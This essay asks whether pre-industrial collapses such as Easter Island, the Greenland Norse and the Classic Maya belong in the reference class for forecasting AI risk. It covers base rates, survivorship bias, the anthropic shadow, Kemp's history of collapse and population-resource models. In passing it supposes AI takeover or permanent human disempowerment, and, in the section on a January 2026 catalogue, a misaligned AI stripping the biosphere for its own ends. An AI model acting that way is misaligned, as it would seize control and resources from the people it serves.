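# Do past societal collapses from self-created hazards belong in the reference class for AI risk?

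## What does it mean to put past collapses in a reference class for AI risk?

Forecasters draw partly on history to estimate the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No society has yet lived alongside machines far more capable than its members, so forecasters look at the outcomes of other dangers that people created, such as nuclear weapons or industrial pollution. Some argue for also including societies that, on a well-known account, ruined themselves long before industry existed: the Polynesians of Easter Island, the Norse farmers of Greenland, and the Maya of the Classic period, who built cities in Central America between about 250 and 900 CE. How adding them would change an estimate depends on how forecasters use such cases.

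### Forecasting from similar cases

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a course in judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked the members to write down, separately, how long the team still needed, and their estimates ranged from eighteen to thirty months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could recall none of the rest taking less than seven years or more than ten. Yet his own estimate, written a few minutes earlier, had been much like everybody else's. The team carried on and finished the textbook eight years later, but the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody used it.

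Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The curriculum team had begun with what Kahneman calls the *inside view*, reasoning from its own plan and the chapters it had already written. Fox answered with an *outside view*, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases rather than the details of the current one. The other curriculum teams made up the *reference class*, the past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to learn from their outcomes. The *base rate* is the share of cases in that class with a given outcome, here 40 per cent for failure.

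A base rate is only the starting point for a forecast. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the right forecast was slightly worse than the rate for the class. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman attributes the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years to luck, and he says the method gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". Choosing a class is not very hard for a railway. Planners of the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail used the method, according to *The outside view*, and they had earlier projects with known costs and opening dates to compare. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable set of earlier advanced AIs.

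### One event, many classes

Fox could have chosen a different reference class even for the textbook project. It was a new curriculum, but it was also a book, a job for a ministry, and something that busy people did on Friday afternoons. There is no reason to expect these kinds of projects to fail equally often. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that an event fits several descriptions and that its probability can change with the description.

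Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects versions of the theories that rival frequentism, including versions of subjectivism, which treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentists, who define probability by how often a thing happens across a run of cases. By Hájek's argument, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling her 10 per cent a personal judgement, because she had to think of the event as one kind of thing or another to arrive at it. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make a great many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. If so, they can't solve it for the arrival of advanced AI, which is an individual case.

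AI also fits an unusual number of descriptions. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. He grants that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented, but thinks it is still worth looking for reference classes. His classes do not include past societal collapses. They fall under six headings: the rise of a species much more intelligent than those around it, known threats of human extinction such as asteroids, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, today's AI systems, and defective products.

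Forecasters who think of AI as a new and more intelligent species will worry because of what humans did to other animals, while those who think of it as an invention will point out that no invention has yet killed everybody. Critics call this kind of exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with its preferred class. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but doesn't think it defeats the use of reference classes. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. That second point is useful in the dispute over collapses, where people who seem to disagree about AI may in fact disagree about which parts of history resemble it.

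### The track-record argument

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave the optimistic reading of history a simple form in July 2023. He called the risks of AI "manageable", as Kelly reports in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle*, and compared AI with the car, which also brought new dangers and after which the public took up seat belts. "We've done it before," he wrote. Notes on the same post in Boston Global Forum's *Bill Gates* (2023) give further examples, among them the arrival of pocket calculators in schools and the fraud laws that had to change for the internet. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

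Premise 1: Humanity has faced serious dangers from its own technology before, and has managed them.

Premise 2: Advanced AI is another danger of that kind.

Conclusion: Humanity will probably manage advanced AI.

This argument takes an outside view. Its first premise supplies a reference class and a base rate, and its second puts AI in that class. A critic can dispute how the cases were counted or deny that AI belongs in the class.

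A similar argument is about fears instead of dangers. Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023, on the website of his venture capital firm a16z, that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar point in a public debate, citing old warnings about writing, the printing press and trains. *AI risk and survivorship bias* reconstructs their reasoning: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people probably overestimate the risks of AI. To answer this argument, a critic needs examples of warnings that came true. Easter Island can hardly provide one, since nobody knows whether any islander gave a warning. The collapses are relevant instead to Gates's version, which is about dangers and how people coped with them, because a ruined society would count against its first premise whether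 or not anybody saw the ruin coming.

Both versions appear in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor. He lists the catastrophes that people have expected from industrial technology (nuclear war, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, global warming, and now AI) and observes that civilisation is still here. But he describes pollution as a danger that people dealt with. Industrial countries developed air scrubbers and lined landfills, replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and paid a fair amount to do so. Landau-Taylor does not rely only on this record, and says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

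His list is weak as a record of success because some of the dangers on it are not over. Thousands of nuclear weapons exist, and people have only managed them so far. The list also starts late. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse before the end of the First World War, and every danger he discusses is industrial. Such a list would leave out a society that wrecked its own land in the ninth or fifteenth century, however well archaeologists had documented it.

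Suppose, with invented numbers, that an optimist counts ten self-made dangers and finds that people managed all ten, so the base rate of failure is zero. Adding three past societies that destroyed themselves raises it to 3 in 13, or 23 per cent. People who favour adding them argue that the optimist's record suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging from a sample that leaves out the failures. But the rate changes easily with the choice of cases. If three other early societies faced similar dangers and coped, they belong in the count too, and the rate falls to 3 in 16, or 19 per cent.

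A danger can also count as "managed" while still doing great harm. Cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, yet most people would agree with Gates that societies have them under control. By August 2026, Gates sounded much less sure that anyone was working to control AI. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, reports a new essay in which Gates complains that leaders are not preparing, says "There is no plan" for entry into the age of AI, and asks governments to build new institutions before unemployment rises sharply. His two positions are compatible. If people brought earlier dangers under control through hard work, their record is a reason for confidence only as long as somebody is doing the work this time.

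### Collapse, and three familiar stories

The definition of *collapse* used here comes from the geographer Jared Diamond, whose book *Collapse* (2005) did much to make the three societies famous. He means a large, lasting loss of population, or of political, economic or social complexity, over a wide area. If the subjects of a kingdom leave its capital and farm elsewhere without a king, the kingdom has collapsed by this definition, even if nobody died as a result.

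Diamond's definition of collapse does not specify a cause. He lists five factors that can contribute to one: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and the society's own response to its problems. He also says that military or economic causes can be enough by themselves, citing Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC and the end of the Soviet Union. The argument about AI requires a narrower category, collapse from a *self-created hazard*, which is a danger that arises from a society's own activity, such as forest clearance, rather than from an earthquake or an invasion. The distinction is not always sharp, since a drought that a society did not cause still does more harm on a hillside that its farmers have stripped of trees.

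The popular versions of the three stories run as follows. They are claims that still have to stand up to the archaeology.

Polynesian settlers on Easter Island (Rapa Nui) cut down its palm forest for fields, for firewood and to move their giant stone statues. With the trees gone, the soil washed away and nobody could build canoes for deep-sea fishing. The islanders starved and fought until most of them were dead, all before the first European ship arrived in 1722.

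Norse settlers brought cattle and sheep to Greenland in the late tenth century. Grazing animals and farmers who cut turf and wood wore out the thin soil. When the climate cooled and trade with Europe dwindled, the settlers clung to European habits, refused to eat fish or learn from the Inuit, and died out in the fifteenth century.

As the Maya of the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, cleared forest to grow maize, their population outgrew what the land could feed. Drought and wars between rival kings also contributed to the collapse, and people abandoned the great cities in the eighth and ninth centuries.

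Even if we take the stories at face value, the people in them were not equally to blame. Easter Island is the only case in which Diamond attributes the collapse entirely to the inhabitants' damage to their environment. For the Maya he adds climate change and hostile neighbours, and for the Norse he adds both of these and lost trade.

### What a case has to show

People who bring up Easter Island in an argument about AI are usually answering three questions in one breath:

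1. Did the society fail?
2. Did it cause its own failure?
3. Does its failure inform the odds for AI?

A case has to pass all three tests. Carthage was completely destroyed, but by a Roman army, so its fall is not evidence of how well people handle dangers they create. An island society that really did ruin itself by cutting down its trees might still be a poor guide to what AI companies and governments will do, if the two situations have too little in common.

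The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. Archaeologists can use pollen, bones and dated ruins to find out whether and when a population fell, and often something about why. Whether felling palms resembles building AI is a judgement about similarity, which excavation can't settle and on which an expert on Polynesia has no special authority. Uncertainty about the answers compounds. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of a yes to each of the three questions, given a yes to the ones before it, should be only about 34 per cent sure that the case counts (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

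Any estimate of the odds also depends on which outcome is meant. People worried about AI may mean that everyone dies, or that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Freitas-Groff distinguishes extinction from what he calls existential risk, which also includes permanent disempowerment. He uses "takeover" for AI control of resources that people would otherwise have. This term is broader in one respect, because a takeover could in theory leave humanity better off.

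A collapse in Diamond's sense is none of these. Rapanui people live on Easter Island today, and millions of people in Mexico and Central America speak Mayan languages. The Norse did disappear from Greenland, but Norse people in Iceland and Norway carried on. At most, then, these societies can show how often people fail to manage a hazard of their own making. To get from there to a probability of catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control, a forecaster needs a second number:

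P(catastrophe) = P(people fail to manage AI) × P(catastrophe, if they fail)

Evidence from the three societies could in principle change our estimate of the first factor on the right. The second factor depends on what an uncontrolled AI would do and how far it could reach, whereas the damage in all three cases stayed within one region.

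## Why do some people want these cases counted?

People who want past collapses counted are mostly responding to optimists. A forum post replying to Andreessen and LeCun rejects their premise that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, because of where the examples for that premise come from.

### Failures left off the list

Fire, writing, printing, trains and computers are on the list of false alarms because each alarmed somebody and then turned out to be safe enough to keep. When the critics of a technology are right, nobody later cites their warning as a needless panic. The post's main example is the airship, which never appears among the false alarms because people who warned against using it for mass transport were correct. Food additives that turned out to cause cancer and pesticides that badly damaged people's health and the environment are missing for the same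 reason.

Once we allow for this selection, the premise is only that people usually overestimate the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*. This is nearly a truism, and it supports the optimist's conclusion about AI only if we also assume that AI will turn out to be safe, which is the point in dispute.

The writer considers the defence that existing regulation will make AI safe as a by-product, since laws against discrimination, for example, already apply to decisions that software makes. The writer concedes that this helps a little, but rules with other purposes may not cover unexpected behaviour. A commenter offered the better defence that the inventions on the list were dangerous at first and people made them safe by trial and error. Engines, for example, used to catch fire often, and engineers learned from the fires and added firewalls and suppression systems. On this view,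 people could do the same with AI, provided that no early error kills or disempowers everybody.

The writer replied that anyone can reverse the argument: many new technologies, such as airships, are unsafe and no amount of trial and error will fix them; AI is a new technology; so AI is probably unsafe. The writer thinks this version is about as convincing as the original, and uses it to argue that neither is any good.

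The objection shows that the optimists' sample is skewed toward successes, but not that the true failure rate is high, because we don't know how many failures are missing. With ten remembered successes, one forgotten failure would make the failure rate 9 per cent, and thirty would make it 75 per cent. The post's writer agrees that a bad argument for safety is no reason to think that AI is unsafe.

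People who bring up Easter Island make the same objection to Gates, but cite societies that ruined themselves instead of airships. The objection fits these cases less well, because survivorship bias hides failures and the fall of Easter Island is famous. Optimists leave it out because their lists cover industrial technology. That is a legitimate choice of reference class if they have a good reason to start there, but the objection holds if they started there only because recent examples came to mind first.

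### Failures that leave no witnesses

If a danger of humanity's own making had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so no list of past failures could include it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this reasoning to predictions of doom. It responds to Ryan Briggs, who had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world and, as far as anyone knows, have always been wrong. The essayist argues that forecasters have to be alive to make forecasts, so they will all find that the world has not ended yet, however dangerous it is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect the *anthropic shadow* and suggest that it leads people to underestimate threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

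The essay's argument extends easily to societal collapse, though that is not its subject. When a society on one island or in one region ruins itself, people elsewhere survive to notice, or archaeologists find the evidence later. If self-inflicted failure can only be visible on that scale, forecasters who ignore regional cases will never see a failure.

Even a regional failure can be forgotten. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of societal collapse, describes Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi with 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants in the late eleventh century. Half of them left within fifty years, and later the surrounding region emptied. Native Americans of the area have no stories about the place, and we know about it only from excavation.

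Readers of the essay on failed apocalypses disputed whether the anthropic shadow should change anybody's estimate. The shadow is the effect by which survivors, on average, see a much safer history than the true odds would suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of striking in some period, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 possible histories, the catastrophe misses 500, and people survive it in 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 histories with survivors, only 50, or 9 per cent, include the catastrophe.

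A commenter named Toby accepted all this but denied that survivors should therefore raise their estimates. He drew the causes as a chain:

P → B → E

Here P is the probability of the catastrophe, B is whether it happened, and E is whether we exist. P affects E only through B, so someone who already knows whether the catastrophe happened learns nothing more about P from being alive.

Toby used a biased coin as an illustration. Somebody flips it hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, may paint a blue tile red. People whose tile stays blue will on average have seen fewer heads than expected from the coin's bias. Their best estimate of the bias is still the share of flips that landed heads. They don't need to adjust it upwards, because a blue tile is also more likely when the coin rarely lands heads, and a full calculation that includes both facts gives the same estimate.

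The essayist answered that a person in the experiment could have seen a red tile, but nobody can observe their own absence. If an assassin killed everyone who was about to get too many heads and told the survivors, the survivors would know that their results were biased. Toby agreed that the cases differ but could not see why that should change the calculation, and the exchange did not settle the question.

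They disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as something that might not have happened. If so, a long history without extinction is some evidence that the danger is low. Otherwise, it is no evidence either way about dangers that would have left no survivors. Since neither view makes that history a sign of *high* danger, the essayist can say that past survival should not reassure us, as the title does, but can't use it to derive a high estimate of AI risk.

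The dispute hardly matters for regional collapses. The rest of humanity would have survived whatever happened on Easter Island, so there would still be people today to count the case. This makes regional collapses better evidence than the absence of extinctions and is a good reason to look at them, but it doesn't make them evidence about extinction.

### The same pattern of gain and harm

Other people want the old cases counted because they think the incentives were like those in AI development. In the popular accounts, the activity that ruined each society had also made it prosper. Clearing forest fed more Maya, and grazing cattle and sheep made it possible for the Norse to live in Greenland. The people who gained most could also leave others to bear the harm. For example, a chief got his statue, and the resulting erosion damaged fields that other families or their grandchildren farmed.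 A society can do itself great harm in this way without anyone intending it.

Applied to AI, the argument is that companies and governments gain profit and power from more capable systems, while everyone bears the risk of losing control, including people who would have refused it. A long essay from January 2026 makes this argument in a catalogue of precedents for thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong. It compares AI development with burning fossil fuels, overusing antibiotics and selling leaded petrol, which benefit the seller or user at once and harm strangers later. A passage on competition describes fishing fleets emptying the North Atlantic of cod because any crew that held back would only leave more for its rivals.

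The catalogue relies less on pre-industrial ecological collapse than that argument would lead one to expect. It has one short paragraph on deforestation and exhausted soil, which mentions classical Mediterranean farming and the standard story of Easter Island. It does not mention the Greenland Norse or the Maya. Most of its historical precedents are conquests, such as Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs and Pizarro's defeat of the Incas, or institutions, such as the Praetorian Guard, which existed to protect Roman emperors but ended up choosing them, and the East India Company, which started as a trading firm and came to rule much of India.

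The conquests support a different argument about AI, in which humanity is like the Aztecs, facing a more capable opponent. Even in the paragraph that mentions Easter Island, the islanders correspond to a misaligned AI that strips the biosphere for its own short-term ends. A forecaster can't use either comparison to estimate how often people bring dangers they created under control. The catalogue couldn't provide that rate anyway, because the writer picked each precedent for the harm it did.

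### Luke Kemp's history of collapse

Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), offers the fullest case for learning about modern dangers from old collapses. He spent seven years on his book *Goliath's Curse*. Carrington (2025) says in the *Guardian* interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’* that the book covers the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. That figure counts the societies covered, though it is easy to misread as a count of collapses.

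The number comes from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset. It covers over 300 states according to Kemp's introduction, or over 440 according to CSER, from the first Egyptian dynasties in about 3100 BCE to 2021. It lists the dates when historians commonly agree each state began and ended. A state here means a set of central institutions that imposes rules on the people of a territory and extracts resources from them by force. The definition of an ending varies between versions of the dataset, from the conventional close of a historical period to the loss of independence for 25 years.

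By these definitions, a state can end while most of its people carry on much as before. Kemp himself says every past state has ended, but most did not end in societal collapse. He keeps that term for cases where government, economy and population all fall apart together, fairly quickly and for a long time. The states lasted 326 years on average, and the largest empires only 155. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. Short-lived states are more likely to be missing from the record, so a list like this may have its own survivorship bias.

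Kemp explains collapse through what he calls Goliaths, sets of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy. Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, lists the three conditions they need to grow: resources that people can see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a few can monopolise, such as bronze ones; and land that is hard to leave. Rulers then compete for status and extract more and more from everyone else. Eventually people rebel, or the weakened society can't cope with a drought or some other shock.

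His example of an early collapse is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey. For about a thousand years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then the houses began to differ, and economists have estimated that inequality doubled within three centuries. The settlement was empty a few centuries later.

Wismayer writes that signs of inequality increased before the decline in almost every case, with bigger houses for some, richer graves and grander monuments. This pattern would be stronger evidence if inequality had risen less often in societies that did not decline. Kemp also warns that the evidence is lopsided, since the rich leave palaces and inscriptions while farmers leave little. Townspeople who return to farming almost disappear from the archaeological record, so it can be hard to tell whether they died or moved.

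He also doubts that collapse is always a disaster. He reports that in the decade after the Somali state fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. If many ancient subjects were likewise better off without their kings, a forecaster who counts every collapse as a failure is judging those cases by how the kings fared rather than their subjects.

Kemp treats AI as one of several dangers with a common cause. He observes that arms-control agreements in the 1980s led to cuts of about 80 per cent in nuclear stockpiles but left the rivalry between states in place, and new arms races followed. He therefore considers work on controllable AI useful but short-sighted unless someone also deals with the competition between companies and between countries.

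He blames a small number of people for that competition. Wismayer reports his view that hierarchies tend to promote people high in psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and that corporations select for much the same traits. ZME Science's *Self-termination is most likely* quotes him as saying that corporations and algorithms are "amplifying the worst of us". His remedy is to let ordinary citizens decide. Some physicists saw a slight chance that the first atomic test in 1945 would ignite the atmosphere, and he is almost certain that a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans would have voted against it. That is a guess, but it explains his complaint about AI. Gates passes over who took the risks and who had a say when he writes that "we" have handled such things before.

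Kemp also argues that ancient collapses are relevant today. Societies still depend on captured energy, dense settlement and hierarchy, and to a greater degree than before. An average European now uses around 230,000 calories a day from all sources, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. People still get about two-thirds of their food energy from wheat, rice and maize, and human psychology has not changed. These similarities make it plausible that a modern society could collapse, but they have less to do with whether engineers can control an AI system.

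His case doesn't depend on Diamond's examples of Easter Island, Greenland and the Maya either. He calls them helpful but "not necessarily the most instructive" for a connected world, because most were small, isolated communities and the Maya lived in an unusual tropical environment with fragile soil. He finds a closer parallel in the Late Bronze Age, when trading empires around the eastern Mediterranean fell within a century of one another. Wismayer goes further and says researchers have debunked Diamond's account of Easter Island.

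Reviewers have mostly objected to other parts of the book. Ted Trainer, in Resilience's *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), agrees with Kemp that rule by greedy elites is the problem but calls his view of how states arose debatable. He thinks Kemp's proposals for taxes, debt relief and breaking up monopolies are naive, because the elites in power would have to allow them, and he complains that Kemp hardly mentions capitalism. A columnist for Scoop, a New Zealand news site, attacks the idea of drawing lessons about humanity's future from its past, and accuses Kemp of taking his beliefs about human nature for granted. The columnist agrees with Kemp on one point, that past collapses were regional and often did most people good, whereas a collapse today would be global.

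Kemp's estimate of the odds is also unclear. He told Carrington that "self-termination is most likely", while an encyclopedia entry on his book, *Goliath's Curse*, cites a *New York Times* review whose headline put the chance of apocalypse at one in three. The dates in MOROS can't support either estimate by themselves, because they show how long states lasted, not which dangers those states created or how they handled them.

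## How could a society ruin what it depends on without anyone choosing to?

In 2003, Diamond was teaching undergraduates in Los Angeles about famous collapses. His students kept asking how the people of Easter Island could have made such an obviously disastrous decision as to cut down all their trees, a question that had not occurred to him. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond (2003) answered that groups can bring about such a disaster in four ways, none of which requires anyone to want it.

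That answer is much of why these cases are tempting as precedents. If ordinary people ruined an island while acting sensibly from day to day, other people could do the same, and we can't put the case down to bad luck as we could if it had taken a mad king.

### Four ways for a group to fail

A group may fail to foresee the problem. Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), a course outline based on Diamond's book, gives three reasons: the group has never faced such a problem, it faced one so long ago that nobody remembers, or it reasons from a false analogy. For example, settlers from warmer Polynesian islands may have expected the palms of Easter Island to grow back as quickly as the coconut palms they knew.

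People may also fail to notice the problem when it arrives. Diamond gives the example of soil nutrients, which are invisible and which nobody could measure before modern chemistry. Managers may be too far away to see what is happening. Large swings from year to year may hide a slow trend, so people come to accept as normal a change that would have alarmed them if it had happened all at once. Diamond calls this *creeping normality*.

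He had applied the idea to Easter Island in *Easter's End*, a 1995 essay in *Discover*, where he guessed that the forest vanished slowly, over decades. In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, the economists Brander and Taylor (1998) estimate that even at its fastest, the forest would have shrunk by no more than 5 per cent in a typical adult lifetime of about thirty years, so an islander would have seen little change since her childhood.

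In *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, a review of some thirty studies, Merico (2017) finds this hard to believe. Later research suggests that about 40 per cent of the islanders lived to between 40 and 55. They also watched their land closely enough to cover fields with stones to keep the soil moist, and probably to dam streams for irrigation.

A group that sees the problem may still not try to solve it, because some members gain by leaving it alone. The Carleton outline sums up their reasoning as "good for me, bad for you and everyone else". The astronomer Martin Rees describes a milder version in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). He compares the public to the proverbial frog in slowly warming water. The politicians he describes know about the danger but have little incentive to deal with something that will probably happen after they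 leave office.

Lastly, a group may try to solve the problem and fail, often because it started late. Diamond's example is the government of Tasmania, which debated what to do about foxes until about June 2002. By the time it committed a million dollars to getting rid of them, there was a considerable risk that the money would be too little.

These stages are a useful checklist, but Diamond derived them from past failures, and almost any failure will fit one of them. They don't show how often groups get through all four. They are also rival explanations of the same event. Islanders who never noticed the forest shrinking can't have been competing for the last of it. Better records would address the failure to notice, while competition would require better rules.

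### The commons and the progress trap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred families share an island forest. Clearing a palm gives a family a patch of field worth ten baskets of food. The island then loses fifty baskets to erosion, and all the families share that loss equally. The family that cleared the palm gains ten baskets and loses half a basket. If all hundred families do the same, each gains ten baskets from its own clearing and loses fifty to the combined erosion.

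The ecologist Garrett Hardin named this the *tragedy of the commons* in 1968. Even if every family foresees the outcome, each is still better off clearing land, because a family that holds back bears nearly the same loss and gets no field.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that depended on a shared resource and found that some had made rules that protected it, while others kept destroying it. Brander and Taylor draw on her work to list conditions that help communities make such rules. The most important is that people agree on what the problem is and understand it correctly; villagers who blame exhausted soil on a lack of rain may respond with more rain dances. It also helps if a new rule treats everyone alike and is easy to enforce, if people care about the future, and if the group is small and its members trust one another.

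Easter Island was small, but Brander and Taylor think it did badly on most of the list. Its palms took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, so hardly anyone who planted a seedling would have lived to benefit. Brander and Taylor concede that scholars know very little about the institutions of societies without writing, and that differences in institutions might explain why some Polynesian islands did better than others.

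The Canadian writer Ronald Wright described the *progress trap* in his 2004 lectures, *A Short History of Progress*. It is an improvement that works so well that people come to depend on it, until it destroys the conditions it needs. In Wright's example, hunters made progress when they learned to kill two mammoths instead of one, but went too far when they learned to drive a whole herd over a cliff, because they could wipe out the animals they depended on. Unlike the ruin of a commons, which happens because each user's damage falls mostly on others, a progress trap could ruin even a single owner if the benefits came well before the damage.

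### People and palms in two equations

Brander and Taylor turned this kind of story into mathematics. Their model is a relative of the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predator and the island's forest and soil as the prey:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − abLS

dL/dt = L(n + f·abS)

S is the stock of forest and soil, L is the number of people, and t is time in decades. The first equation is regrowth minus harvest. K is the largest stock the island can hold. An untouched forest stays at K, and a thinned one grows back at a pace that depends on r. In the harvest term, b is people's taste for what they harvest, which in this model equals the share of their working time they spend harvesting. Each unit of that work brings in aS, because a thick forest is easier to harvest than a thin one. The equation includes no restraint on harvesting, because nobody owns the forest.

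The second equation is about births and deaths. Without any harvest, the population would shrink, because its growth rate n is negative. Each person's share of the harvest is abS, and f converts that share into extra births or fewer deaths.

Brander and Taylor set K at 12,000 to keep the stock about as large as the population, so its units have no meaning of their own. Their other values are:

- r = 0.04, so a sparse forest grows by 4 per cent a decade
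- a = 0.00001, with which a household on the untouched island could feed itself in about a fifth of its time
- b = 0.4, since harvesting probably took somewhat less than half of all labour
- f = 4
- n = −0.1, a loss of 10 per cent a decade without food

Anderies and Bozicevic coded the model separately at Arizona State University. They use the same numbers and also start with 40 settlers and a full forest.

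We can now find the *steady state*, the point at which neither the forest nor the population changes. The population stands still when n + f·abS = 0, which gives

S = 0.1 / (4 × 0.00001 × 0.4) = 6,250

The stock stands still when regrowth equals harvest. Dividing both by S leaves r(1 − S/K) = abL, and so

L = (0.04 / 0.000004) × (1 − 6,250/12,000) ≈ 4,790

About 4,790 people could therefore live on the island indefinitely, with a little over half of the original forest and soil left. This number is the island's *carrying capacity* as the term is used here. (Ecologists also use the term for K, which in this model measures trees and soil.)

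### Why the population overshoots

In the simulation the islanders reach 4,790 and keep going. The reason is that births depend on how much forest is left, whether or not it is shrinking. The equations give these figures for four sizes of the stock:

| Stock of forest and soil | Largest population whose harvest the regrowth replaces | Population growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0 | +9.2% |
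| 9,000 | 2,500 | +4.4% |
| 6,250 | 4,790 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5,830 | −2.0% |

When the stock is down to 9,000, any population above 2,500 is using it up, but people still eat well enough for the population to grow. Growth stops only when the stock reaches 6,250, about 900 years after the landing, when some 10,000 people live on the island. They harvest 250 units a decade, but the forest regrows only 120. The stock and the population therefore both fall for about another 250 years, leaving about 3,800 people in 1722. People in the model harvest as usual throughout this *overshoot*, which means growth past the carrying capacity followed by decline.

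Brander and Taylor then changed only r, raising it from 0.04 to 0.35, their guess for an island with coconut or Fiji fan palms, which bear fruit after seven to ten years. The steady stock is still 6,250, because r does not appear in its formula, but the steady population rises to 41,927. The simulated population peaks at 42,245, less than 1 per cent above that, and then levels off. With the slow palm, scarcity comes generations too late, but a fast-growing forest stays close to the size that the current population can sustain, so people feel scarcity while their numbers are still rising and growth slows in time.

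Brander and Taylor argue that this explains why Easter Island crashed when other large Polynesian islands did not. Its palm was probably the Chilean wine palm, which grew nowhere else in Polynesia. But they call their conversion of fruiting times into values of r "plausible but very rough", and the result depends heavily on it. They say that if r had been 0.15 or 0.2, the crash would have been too small for archaeologists to detect.

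Brander and Taylor also apply the model to twelve Polynesian islands where people settled, then left or died out before Europeans came. Eleven of these had relatively small resources. If K is below 6,250, the model has no steady state with people in it, and Brander and Taylor conclude that settlers would eventually have run the resource down and died out. But their equations suggest that even the untouched stock on such an island is too small to keep births above deaths, so the population would shrink from the day it landed. We could hardly say that those settlers ruined an island that was too poor to support them from the start.

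The model also contains a progress trap. Suppose the islanders invent better tools that double *a*. The tools make people better off for a while, but the extra food leads to extra births until each person's share of the harvest returns to exactly its old level. The steady forest stock falls by half, to 3,125, and the steady population falls from about 4,790 to 3,700.

Foresight might not have prevented a crash. Merico describes a model by Good and Reuveny in which a similar boom and bust occurs even if the islanders have full property rights, or if a planner manages the forest as well as possible with the whole future in view. If the model is right, a crash is poor evidence that the islanders managed their forest badly, and the tragedy of the commons is not needed to explain it. Other models in the review avoid collapse, but only where the population grows slowly enough or the resource renews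 itself fast enough.

Brander and Taylor are careful about applying their result to the present. They left out technological progress, which they say would be a serious omission for the modern world. They also assumed that richer people always have more surviving children, although in rich countries today birth rates fall as incomes rise. If the model included this fall in birth rates, a society could probably escape the cycle once its income rose high enough.

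### From one island to other planets

Twenty years later, astronomers extended the idea to technological civilisations on any planet. In *The Anthropocene Generalized*, Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018) modelled a population that consumes resources to run its civilisation and changes its planet by doing so. According to the news report *Climate Change Killed the Aliens, and It Will Probably Kill Us Too*, they worked from earlier equations for Easter Island. The islanders in those equations run out of trees, but the aliens can also make their planet unfit to live on.

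The simplest version of the model has one energy source. The next adds a second that disturbs the planet less, and the last lets the climate run away once it has changed far enough. The simulated populations follow four kinds of path. Some settle smoothly at a sustainable level, some grow rapidly and then shrink sharply before they settle, some collapse completely, and some collapse even though they switched to the cleaner source. Adam Frank, the lead author, told the University of Rochester's press office that the last path is the most frightening: "if you waited too long, you could still have your population collapse". This path corresponds to Diamond's fourth stage, in which people try to solve the problem and fail.

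The model relies on substantial assumptions, including that every source of energy does some harm. *How do we know there is such a thing as a long-term version of our kind of civilization?*, a forum post on the work, defends this assumption by pointing out that even wind power takes up space and materials. It adds that burning things is both the simplest source of energy and the most harmful, so a young civilisation will probably begin with it. The equations also treat a whole civilisation as one population, with no rival states and no politics.

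The team also treated the collapse of Easter Island as fact. The university's press release describes a drop from 10,000 people to about 2,000 by the eighteenth century, caused by depleted resources. Because the models assume this history, their results can't confirm it.

The assumptions matter even more in *Anthropocene-Generalized*, a later draft by Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2020). In their model, energy use raises the birth rate, warming raises the death rate, and the civilisation has no way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. As they note, temperature then has no steady state except one with no people. Decline is therefore certain from the start, and the simulation can only show when it comes and how fast. The timing depends largely on the ratio between the speeds of population growth and climate change, much as Easter Island's fate in the older model depended on how fast people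 multiplied and palms grew.

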